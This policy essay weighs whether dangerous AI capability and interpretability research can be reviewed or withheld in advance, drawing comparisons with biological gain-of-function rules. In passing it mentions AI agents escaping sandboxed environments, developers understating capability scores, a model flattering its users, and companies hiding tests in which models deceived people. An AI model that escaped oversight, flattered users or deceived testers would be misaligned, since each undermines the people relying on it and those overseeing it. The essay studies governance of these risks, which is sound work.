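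Even this review of training is new and unfinished. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, structured and evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and the company called them an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

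Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's life than any of OpenAI's pauses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that a model acts as people intend. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that before Anthropic uses a significant algorithmic advance in training, it also assesses the advance's safety and how easily people can monitor the resulting model. This is closer to reviewing a capability result than a release decision is, because the company examines the method before building a large model with it. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve future ones, and the company chose that length itself.

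## Whether dangerous AI capability work can be defined in advance

The capability thresholds that AI companies have adopted apply to models that already exist. To review AI capability work before it starts, a committee would need a criterion that covers the dangerous projects but not most of machine learning.

### Proposals to extend DURC to AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, proposed treating research on powerful generative AI as dual-use research of concern (DURC). They took seven effects that US biosecurity advisers listed in 2007 and wrote an AI counterpart for each. Making a germ more harmful corresponds to using language models for disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks. Disrupting immunity corresponds to outpacing countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking software. A wider host range corresponds to lower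 costs that let more people misuse a model, and a more susceptible host population corresponds to a society that relies on AI-generated text.

They conclude that research on language models meets the criteria, though they do not want to prohibit it. But their seven counterparts to the biology criteria mostly describe language models in general, whereas the biology policies concerned what one experiment would do to one germ. A project to summarise hospital notes would match several of the seven, because it uses a cheap technology on which people increasingly depend. A committee therefore could not use the list to decide which of two language-model projects to examine.

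Grinbaum and Adomaitis's recommendations suit a whole technology better than a single project. They want standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent human testers, better training data, hidden watermarks in a model's output, and norms that divide responsibility among developers, platforms and users. Several of these apply only once a model exists. They also point out that laboratories could hardly apply the wording of the original framework. US guidance told biologists to consider both "plausible" scenarios and "highly unlikely but still credible" ones, across fourteen kinds of damage.

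Brenneis (2025) argues in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* that, because AI is hard to govern, researchers should assess risks early, with checklists and pre-registration (recording a plan before the work starts). Research ethics committees would evaluate possible misuse through a process tailored to AI, much as medical committees review trials. The committees would see plans early enough, but their checklists would still need questions that separate dangerous projects from harmless ones. Hähnel, in *Conceptualizing dual use*, argues that several factors together make something dual-use, and proposes classifying the risks along three dimensions.

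Some newer proposals would change the rules for biology instead. Norman and Bailey propose in a Nature article, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, that DURC policies for virology should reflect risks from AI. That could improve the review of virus experiments, but it would not change the oversight of research on automated hacking.

### Four possible triggers

A list of subjects is the simplest definition to apply. It might name automated hacking, the design of pathogens, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI agents do AI research to improve themselves. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating self-improvement research as a special case because of its unusual risks. A list that named automated hacking would have covered all 54 of the papers on hacking agents that Happe and Cito collected. It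 would miss a general advance in reasoning that made every model better at hacking if the team had tested it only on mathematics. The list is also easy to evade, because a team can call its hacking agent a tool for checking code. Relabeling would not exempt a lab that holds plague bacteria from a list of pathogens.

A definition based on outcomes is harder to evade by retitling a project. An outcome list for AI, like the one in the July 2026 biology policy, would cover any project that might, for example, let an unskilled person break into well-defended systems. But such a list misses outcomes nobody foresees, and an investigator can avoid it by predicting modest results. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the biology policy's case-by-case review of borderline projects, because no set of lists can cover everything the life sciences will produce.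 The wording is still unsettled even in biology. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (September 2026) recommended that federal agencies adopt objective criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research.

A compute threshold requires review of any training run that uses more than a set number of calculations. Reviewers can apply it without judging the run's purpose, and developers planning a very large run know its approximate size in advance. Tomašev and colleagues consider computing power the most robust point of control, since people can easily copy algorithms and data.

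Small experiments would fall below such a threshold. Eight H100 chips, each performing roughly 10^15 operations per second at full speed, would need about 400 years to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. Yet around half of the algorithmic innovations in Barnett's study came from work that needed less capacity than eight H100s. A developer could also avoid review by distilling a stronger model's abilities into a smaller one, or by dividing the training into stages and counting each separately. Even without evasion, more models would fall below the threshold as training methods improve. If a run needs 2 × 10^26 operations today and a new method makes training four times as efficient, the same model will need only 5 × 10^25 and will no longer require review. A regulator could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more harmless models.

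The remaining option is to measure what a model can do and require review above a set score. The company frameworks use this approach, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies it to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, borrowing from research that estimates the risks of gain-of-function experiments. A measurement can reveal a dangerous ability whatever the model's size or stated purpose, but only after someone has trained the model.

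The measurement can also overstate or understate a model's capability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a test of laboratory troubleshooting in which the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. A high score on written questions does not prove that a model could guide a whole experiment, and the model may have seen similar questions in training. A model tested alone may also look weaker than it would with software tools and a system for planning its steps, so a developer who wants a low score can leave out the tools.

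Measurement is more useful in advance when a team plans to train an existing model further, because reviewers can test that model before the work begins. A high score in hacking would justify a closer look at the plan. If the team plans to train a model from scratch, reviewers could only draw comparisons with its predecessors.

### Two projects on one form

Two hypothetical projects show how an outcome list would work. In the first, a university team has an idea for training language models to the same standard with a quarter of the computing power. In the second, a team plans to train an existing model further on records of past software flaws so that it can find new ones for programmers to fix.

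The form below adapts the seven counterparts that Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed so that each question is about what the project itself would add. The answers are ones an honest investigator might give.

| Could the project... | Cheaper training method | Flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| make a known kind of attack more harmful? | Not directly, though later models trained this way might | Yes, if attackers find flaws before programmers repair them |
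| weaken a defence? | No | Yes, if someone uses it on security software |
| make harmful activity harder to detect or control? | No | Possibly, since defenders do not know to watch for an unknown flaw |
| help harmful code or text to spread or disguise itself? | No | Only if the model also writes attack programs |
| let more people cause harm? | Yes, because training costs less | Yes, because finding flaws takes less skill |
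| make people more vulnerable? | No | Yes, until programmers repair the flaws |
| create a new kind of harm? | Impossible to say | Unlikely, since it learns from known types of flaw |

The form works for the flaw-finding model, because a committee would see at once that the project needs attention and could write a sensible risk mitigation plan. The team might test the model only on isolated copies of software, report flaws privately to the people who maintain the programs, and keep the model's weights off the internet. But the committee could not use the form to settle whether the project is worth the risk, because the same ability would help both attackers and programmers.

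Only one question on the form gets a firm yes for the cheaper training method, and it would get the same answer for any research that makes AI less expensive, including work on faster chips. If that one yes is enough to require review, the committee will receive a large share of the field's research; otherwise, a method that could cut the cost of training a dangerous model from $100 million to $25 million will go unreviewed.

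The investigator in this case isn't hiding anything. The harm depends on which models other people later train, which nobody knows when the project begins. The committee could ask whether the saving will hold for very large models, but the team would have to run a large experiment to find out, and the committee is supposed to decide before the work starts.

### Where the comparison with biology weakens

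General advances in AI tend to increase useful and harmful abilities together. *Thorny Roses* cites an argument that this makes it infeasible to halt machine learning in harmful directions, and that regulation should instead forbid misuse of the research. Sometimes a small change is enough to turn a useful model into a harmful one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recounts how researchers reversed the objective of a drug discovery model so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had produced tens of thousands of candidates, although a committee reading the original plan would have seen a tool for making drugs safer.

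Biology also has general methods, such as DNA sequencing, that both vaccine makers and attackers can use. The DURC policies covered certain experiments on listed germs, rather than sequencing itself. This was workable because a better sequencing machine does little harm until somebody uses it on a dangerous germ. With AI, harmful use may require only a typed request or a reversed objective. The comparison therefore supports reviewing specialised projects such as the flaw-finding model, but offers little help with the cheaper training method.

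Another difficulty is that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), says of predicting AI capabilities, "We're constantly surprised." But biologists also get unexpected results, and the July 2026 policy deals with them through its duty to halt and report. An AI developer could have a similar duty to test a model at intervals during training, and to stop and notify a reviewer if the model passed a set score. Stopping is technically simple because the developer can save the weights and resume later. OpenAI interrupted some of its training twice in 2026.

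This reply works well for large training runs if somebody runs the right tests. In the tuberculosis example, the team was already measuring which bacteria survived an antibiotic, so a resistant culture would show up in the results. During a training run, developers measure how well a model does its training tasks, which may reveal nothing about its ability to design a toxin. Some abilities also appear later, when users connect the model to tools or train it further. If the developer has published the weights by then, nobody can halt their use. A duty to halt also does little to contain a training method, because once the experiment shows that the method works, the researchers already know how to use it.

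Copying makes such mistakes harder to correct. Grinbaum and Adomaitis contrast language models with nuclear weapons, which need rare materials under international monitoring. A pathogen's genetic sequence is as easy to copy as a model's weights, but someone who downloads it still has to make the pathogen, which remains difficult. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. Hong and colleagues, however, found no significant benefit in the laboratory. Breaking into a computer involves no laboratory work, so a missed hacking project may do harm sooner than a missed pathogen project, though running a large model still takes suitable hardware.

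AI agents also make it harder to define a project for a committee to approve. An agent may propose an experiment, run it and use the result to choose another before a committee could meet. Tomašev and colleagues expect ethics boards to receive many more AI-generated proposals, and suggest that automated checks could handle the standard, low-risk ones while people decide the sensitive ones. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily.

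A board could instead approve a programme of experiments and set limits on what the agents may do. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* suggests requiring explicit, recorded human permission before an AI system starts a physical experiment, makes an irreversible intervention or releases an agent that can modify itself. These events are much rarer than experiments on a computer, so people could realistically review them. But a capability experiment inside a company may involve none of them. For self-improvement research, Tomašev and colleagues would add closed environments where agents cannot use the internet or acquire more computing power. Such limits reduce the danger of an escape but do not stop the agents from finding a method that makes dangerous models cheaper.

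### The arithmetic of screening

Even a good reviewer will raise many false alarms if dangerous work is rare. Suppose a reviewer screens 100,000 AI papers, of which 100 are dangerous. The reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous papers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That produces 90 true flags and 4,995 false ones, so about one flag in 57 is correct, and ten dangerous papers get through. If experts spend two hours on each flag, they will need more than 10,000 hours, or about six people working full-time for a year.

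The same arithmetic applies to plans. If *p* is the share of projects that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous projects that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of harmless projects that the reviewer wrongly flags, then the reviewer raises *f*(1 − *p*) / (*sp*) false flags for each true one. With the figures above, that is 55.5. To reduce it to one with the same pool, the reviewer would have to wrongly flag only about 0.09% of harmless papers instead of 5%.

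Narrowing a rule's scope is often easier than finding a reviewer that accurate. Suppose the rule covers only 2,000 of the papers, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones.

| | All papers | Narrower scope |
|---|---|---|
| Papers screened | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Dangerous papers among them | 100 | 80 |
| True flags | 90 | 72 |
| False flags | 4,995 | 96 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.8% | 43% |
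| Dangerous papers missed in total | 10 | 28 |

The experts now read 168 papers instead of 5,085, but they miss 18 more dangerous ones, mostly because the rule never covered them. The ratio improves because the narrower pool has a higher share of dangerous papers. Screening 2,000 papers at random would leave the ratio about the same. Authors may also learn where the boundary lies and describe their work so that it falls outside.

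A second reviewer can help without narrowing the scope. If the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent, checking all 5,085 flags leaves about 81 true and 250 false ones. Two people with the same training, or two copies of the same AI model, would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

Nobody knows what share of AI research is dangerous, and the answer depends on how "dangerous" is defined. In biology, however, broad screening is already required. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), universities and other US institutions with federal life-sciences funding must check all their proposed and ongoing life-sciences research, including work that nobody considers risky. RAND's recommended criteria are meant to help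 both experts and AI systems carry out such reviews. An AI reviewer could read every proposal cheaply, but people would still have to deal with its false alarms.

### Pathogen data as a narrow trigger

Biological design models offer a better chance of a narrow rule. They learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, much as language models learn from text. Regulating them by capability is still difficult, because the risk depends on how they are used. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* rates protein design as a moderate risk by itself, but a greater one if the user can also order synthetic DNA. Many of the tools are also already public. One analysis examined 57 advanced tools in detail and found that 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

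In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controlling some biological data before AI developers can obtain it. They divide biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with higher levels for data they expect to contribute more to dangerous abilities.

| Level | Main kinds of data | Control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
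| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect organisms such as animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, with records of use and download limits |
| 2 | Host range, stability or evasion of detection, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence or resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
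| 4 | Changes that make viruses with pandemic potential in people more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would run their programs there instead of downloading the data, and could take out only results that had been checked. If they trained a model there on the most hazardous data, they could not take out its weights. Medical researchers already use similar systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

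Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits a model's abilities. ESM3's developers left viral proteins out of the training data for their protein-design model, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and other organisms with complex cells from the training data for their DNA model, and it did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 further on 110 human-infecting viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity. Others can thus partly undo a developer's precaution if the data remains available, which is a reason to control the data itself.

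This trigger suits advance review because a laboratory knows what it will measure before it begins. A team that plans to test how thousands of mutations affect a virus's ability to infect human cells can state the virus, the property and the amount of data. Producing such data takes expertise and equipment, so there are fewer projects to check than in machine learning as a whole. Under the proposal, the lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would also cover privately funded laboratories.

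The definitions still need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the DURC policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated", yet they use the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. They propose that the board replace these general descriptions with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Such a list would be much easier to apply, but it could become outdated. They want the board to revise the details regularly because both AI and the collection of pathogen data are advancing rapidly. Newsmax reports that Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, acknowledges that no expert-backed framework yet identifies which datasets pose a meaningful risk.

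The plan also depends on models needing data closely related to the ability in question. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict how well viruses replicate and spread from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that levels 3 and 4 mainly protect. If future models can work out more from ordinary sequences, the levels will have to change. ESM3 is already an example of the limits of leaving data out. In tests reported in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, it reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts.

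The proposed rules would cover only new data, because nobody can withdraw the sequences already on the internet. They would also lift restrictions on any pathogen that was causing a major outbreak, so that health workers could share results quickly. That exception is sensible, but data released during an outbreak would stay available afterwards. Other countries would need similar rules, or a laboratory abroad could publish the same measurements.

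These gaps make the trigger incomplete, but it still covers a recognisable kind of work early enough for somebody to act. According to Newsmax, more than 100 researchers have endorsed the general approach, and they want most biological data to stay open. The approach would be hard to extend to the two invented projects. Records of past software flaws are public so that programmers can learn from them and repair their systems, and the cheaper training method needs no special data.

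## Whether capability and interpretability results can be withheld

A committee may fail to recognise a dangerous training method before anyone tries it, but its discoverers can still withhold it once it works. AI companies already withhold many results, usually without being asked, and their experience gives some idea of what secrecy can achieve. Deciding whether to withhold interpretability results is harder, because safety researchers may need them.

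### What Google DeepMind keeps back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy intended to protect the company's lead. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One scientist could not imagine the laboratory giving away the transformer papers now. The transformer is the network design behind most of today's language models, and competitors could build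 on it because Google researchers had published it.

Seven scientists can describe the rules but cannot say how many papers the rules have stopped. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, supports their account from his own experience in *Career update*. He wrote that approval for papers at DeepMind had become considerably harder to get since he joined, and that he no longer felt able to do the work he considered most important. He believed scientists should report results without publicity or legalistic hedging, and said the leadership did not share that belief.

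### Proofs without the model

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model that the public could not use. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from a test of roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI also released shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for ten groups, and versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the model's name.

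A proof in number theory does not usually make an AI system more capable. The capability result is the method OpenAI used to build a model that could find the proof. The manuscripts show that such a model exists but contain little about the method.

OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and not to use them as marketing. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power but did not disclose the model or the prompts. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the panel also disapproved of companies testing closed models on hard mathematical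 problems at all. The panel feared a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else in the field, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

Publication exposed mistakes within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. More errors may surface, since Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve as well. Those failures would help outsiders judge how capable the model is.

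OpenAI was more secretive about a later result. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. It gave the 1,147-page proof to five outside physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied. They published the Lean version, about a million lines of code, but not the written proof, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* noted that nobody had explained why.

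Withholding the written proof soon made little difference. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive similar documents from it. The physicists released the proof later that month. The other groups' documents may have differed from it, but the episode suggests that withholding part of a result has become harder. By contrast, a reader would have needed a laboratory and ferrets to reconstruct the methods that the NSABB proposed cutting from the H5N1 papers.

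### Caution or commercial advantage

Outsiders can't tell whether a paper is being withheld for safety or for profit. A six-month embargo on a new training method would give other people time to prepare for stronger models, but it would also give Google a six-month lead. The motives behind the Yang–Mills delay are also in dispute. OpenAI said it had first waited for the Lean version because the work was long and complex. The physicists said they had a responsibility to check an unexpected claim before distributing it. But OpenAI had already announced the claim. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, objects that a month of secrecy kept experts from challenging misleading publicity. The mathematicians' panel had called for immediate release, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

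A company's other decisions can suggest its motive for withholding research. If it considers a method too dangerous to publish, it should hesitate to use the method in its own products. It should also be willing to publish findings that embarrass it, and DeepMind does badly on this second test. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times the company had held back work in which Google's models performed worse. They said it had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. That decision is harder to interpret, because details of an unrepaired weakness could help attackers.

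Keeping a dangerous method secret protects the public equally well whatever the motive. But a company that hides a method for profit will reveal it once that becomes profitable, perhaps to attract scientists or impress investors. It also has no reason to warn the people the method might harm. An outside reviewer who could read the withheld paper could tell whether it described a real danger, as Breit's reviewers could in 1940, but the vetting that the DeepMind scientists described takes place inside the company.

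### How long a secret lasts

Withholding a result protects people only until somebody else discovers it, or until an employee leaks it or takes it to another company.

A withheld method stays secret for much less time when more rivals are looking for it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each rival has a 10% chance of finding the method each month. With one rival, the secret lasts ten months on average. With five working independently, the chance that at least one finds it in a given month is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41, so the secret lasts about two and a half months on average.

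A company shortens this time if it announces what it has achieved, even without revealing how, because rivals learn that the search is worth the money. If the announcement doubled each rival's monthly chance to 20%, the average would fall to about a month and a half. In a similar case in mathematics, Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI put its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved questions, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI then spent millions of dollars on computing power for the effort.

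Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. That figure is a rough guide to *t*, because it compares what the models can do, not how they were developed. An open developer may catch up by using a different method, more computing power, or distillation, which means training on the closed model's outputs. Distillation requires access to those outputs, so a model that a company never releases might keep its lead for longer. For a particular method, *t* could also be close to zero, because a closed rival may already have found it and withheld it too.

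The value of four months depends on what people do with them. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, programmers could fix many of them in that time, provided somebody told them where to look. A cheaper training method exposes no such flaws for them to fix. Other people may use the time to write laws or improve safeguards, but they probably won't if they don't know the method exists, and the company that found it can keep using it in the meantime.

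Secrecy also harms science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an AI-generated disproof of a geometry conjecture, which the company shared in May 2026, has already inspired further work. Researchers who distrust the companies may become more secretive too. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University suggested some mathematicians fear they unwittingly contributed to OpenAI's results by using AI tools, and may talk less openly about their research.

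### How induction heads inspired new designs

Interpretability research can help people improve models as well as understand them. The best-known example involves induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and components called attention heads let each token draw on information from earlier ones. An induction head continues a pattern that has appeared before. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again, the head finds the token that followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. It can do this because a head in an earlier layer has recorded, at each token, which token came before it.

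Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computing it needs grows with the square of the text's length *n*. A text ten times as long needs about 100 times as much. Designers have tried to replace most of the attention with state space models, which carry forward a compressed summary of the earlier text and need computing that grows roughly with *n* log *n*. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens then takes only about 13 times as much computing, but the summary may lose the detail needed to recall what followed the first "Ada".

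H3, a language model architecture published in December 2022, uses state space models in this way. According to Wache's *Interpretability externalities case study*, its designers drew on research into induction heads. They sketched how a two-layer attention model could perform associative recall, in which a model sees pairs of items and must then supply the partner of a given one, and they credited the induction-heads paper for the idea. Hyena, a later architecture, builds on H3. Wache notes that its designers also thanked researchers who had studied how transformers work inside, saying the project would not have been possible without them.

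Wache doubted that either architecture would speed up AI much or become the state of the art, but the two made Wache take the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously. Someone in the same discussion replied that other teams had credited interpretability for similar advances, and that none of those advances had lasted as models grew.

Christopher Potts of Stanford University takes a more favourable view of the record. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he counts H3 among many cases in which interpretability improved models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for analysing image networks to find a classifier that was then the best on a standard test. He also points to positional encodings, which give a transformer the order of its tokens. Researchers studied the limitations of early versions and found better encodings,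 which helped current models handle very long texts.

The positional encodings are strong evidence that a gain of this kind can last. But Potts describes that work as interpretability "in a broad sense", and a defender of publication could call it ordinary engineering. So the disagreement over the record is partly about what counts as interpretability.

Potts is less positive about safety, where he wrote that he still had no success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour. The company fixed the problem by changing the model's later training and standing instructions, as far as the public knows without needing to examine its internal workings. On this evidence, up to August 2025 interpretability had done more to improve AI models than to make them safe.

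### Whether to close interpretability research

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that some interpretability work should eventually become private. He supported the field, guessed that it was not yet close to findings that would greatly improve AI, and accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that a field good enough to make advanced AI safe would first find ways to make AI significantly more powerful, and would have to start working in private before it found them. He considered it much more important to keep direct capability research private.

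His advice may be hard to follow because researchers might recognise the dangerous stage only after publishing the finding that began it. One commenter on Soares's post gives a reason to expect that stage to arrive. Developers have mostly improved their models by trial and error, but this may become too costly as models become more expensive, and developers may then look to interpretability for ideas.

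One participant in the discussion of Wache's post argued, more pessimistically, that a finding that helps with both capabilities and safety will mostly speed up capabilities, because more people work on capabilities and their task is easier. But another participant pointed out that an easy problem may already have many solutions, so one more would add little, while the first workable solution to a hard problem could be hugely valuable. A reliable way to detect when a model is lying might be that valuable for safety, even if it also helped companies sell more dependable chatbots.

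A commenter on Soares's post raises another objection to secrecy, comparing interpretability to software that thousands of people improve by using it, complaining about it and making small repairs. If the field mainly needs good tools, a closed group will produce worse ones. The commenter would accept AI being six months further advanced in five years if everyone could by then look inside their models fairly easily. If the field instead depends on a few major insights, a small group could keep those secret with less harm to the field.

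It makes more sense to decide case by case whether to withhold a result than to close the whole field now or publish everything. Closing the field would sacrifice a lot to protect a few results, and publishing everything would ignore the exceptional ones. For example, a method for detecting whether a network represents a particular concept is of little help in building a better network, but an explanation of why one architecture learns faster than another could lead directly to a new design.

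A record of harmless publications is only weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Suppose one in 100 interpretability results would do great harm if published and the rest would do none. The chance of publishing 50 in a row without harm would be 0.99^50, or about 0.6, so a long run of harmless papers would be unsurprising even in a risky field.

### Weighing one result

The decision about a single result comes down to comparing its benefit to safety with the harm from the capabilities it adds. Each has to be discounted by the chance that the result would emerge anyway:

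net benefit of publishing = *S*(1 − *q*) − *C*(1 − *r*)

*S* is the benefit if safety researchers get the result, and *C* is the harm if capability researchers get it. Safety researchers would soon get it anyway with probability *q*, and capability researchers with probability *r*.

People often defend publication on the ground that somebody else would find the result anyway. This argument favours publication only if capability researchers are more likely than safety researchers to find the result by themselves. If *q* and *r* in the formula are equal, rediscovery reduces the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, so it cannot make a harmful publication beneficial. It is plausible that capability researchers are more likely to find many results, since there are more of them and they have more computing power.

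Suppose, using invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *C* is 12, *q* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.6. Publishing has a benefit of 8 and a harm of 4.8, so it does more good than harm, even though *C* is larger than *S*. If *r* were only 0.2, the harm would be 9.6 and publication would be a mistake.

The authors could also share the result with a small group of safety researchers. The table is based on an assumed 10% chance that the group leaks the result to capability researchers, and it excludes any benefit to safety from a leak.

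| Choice | Benefit to safety | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Share with a group that achieves 60% of the benefit | 4.8 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Share with a group that achieves 30% of the benefit | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Tell nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these figures, sharing is better than publishing if the group can achieve more than 46% of the benefit. But a larger group is more likely to leak the result. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking it, a group of about five has the 10% chance of a leak shown in the table, and a group of 50 would have to achieve about 78% of the benefit for sharing to be better than publishing.

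Nobody can measure *S* or *C* precisely, and researchers who want to publish will tend to overestimate the benefit. The formula is still useful because it separates questions that different people can answer. Safety researchers can judge how many colleagues need a result, while people who build large models can better judge whether it would help them.

### Ways of sharing a result

Soares would like a network of people from different organisations who share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Some commenters on his post suggested confidentiality agreements, a central list of trusted people and secure channels. This would let researchers share findings beyond their own team without publishing them. But someone would have to decide whom to admit, and a list of friends could easily exclude an unknown student with a good idea. Members who work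 at AI companies would also have to promise not to use knowledge that could benefit their employers, and members elsewhere would find it hard to check whether they kept that promise.

Researchers could also delay publication for a fixed period while they warn the people affected. This suits a finding about a weakness in a particular model, because the developer can use the time to fix the weakness. The researchers should be free to publish when the period ends, unless somebody gives a good reason for extending it. Without a deadline, a developer that dislikes the finding could keep the weakness secret by putting off the repair.

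A panel drawn from several organisations could review the doubtful cases. It would need safety researchers, people who have trained large models, and outsiders with no financial interest in the result. Authors could first send the panel a short description, so that only a few reviewers had to see the details. A joint decision would reduce the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

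Such reviews could be difficult. The five physicists on the Yang–Mills committee checked that the Lean code matched the problem it was supposed to solve, but said they did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof. A panel on dangerous AI results would have to confirm that a result was correct and also predict what other people could build with it. If AI systems write more of the research, reviewers may increasingly face results that no human author can explain.

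### Safety findings that stay inside companies

A company allowed to withhold dangerous research can also use danger as an excuse to withhold other results. It might hide a test in which its model deceived people, to avoid bad publicity or new regulation. It might keep a good safety technique to itself to advertise a more reliable product. Other companies would then release models without that technique, and outside researchers would spend time rediscovering it.

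A company that has not published a safety finding is not necessarily hoarding it. Writing a paper takes time, and many experiments produce nothing worth reporting. Some safety research also has commercial value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, began partly as a way to make AI follow human intentions, and it helped turn language models into popular chatbots. A company could honestly classify such a method as safety research, capability research or both.

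Information about the risks of a model already in public use is a clearer case. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risk assessments. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how developers built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page version three weeks later. The delay left the public without the company's account of the risks and did not keep the model from anyone who might misuse it.

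Companies can often report a danger without explaining how to exploit it. They can state that a model helped testers break into a computer, how often it succeeded and which safeguards failed, while withholding the prompts and the software flaws it used. An outside reviewer could check the full record and confirm that the public version was fair. The reviewer could also publish how many safety findings each company had withheld, with a general reason for each and the date when the company would next consider releasing them.

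## Who could enforce restrictions on AI developers

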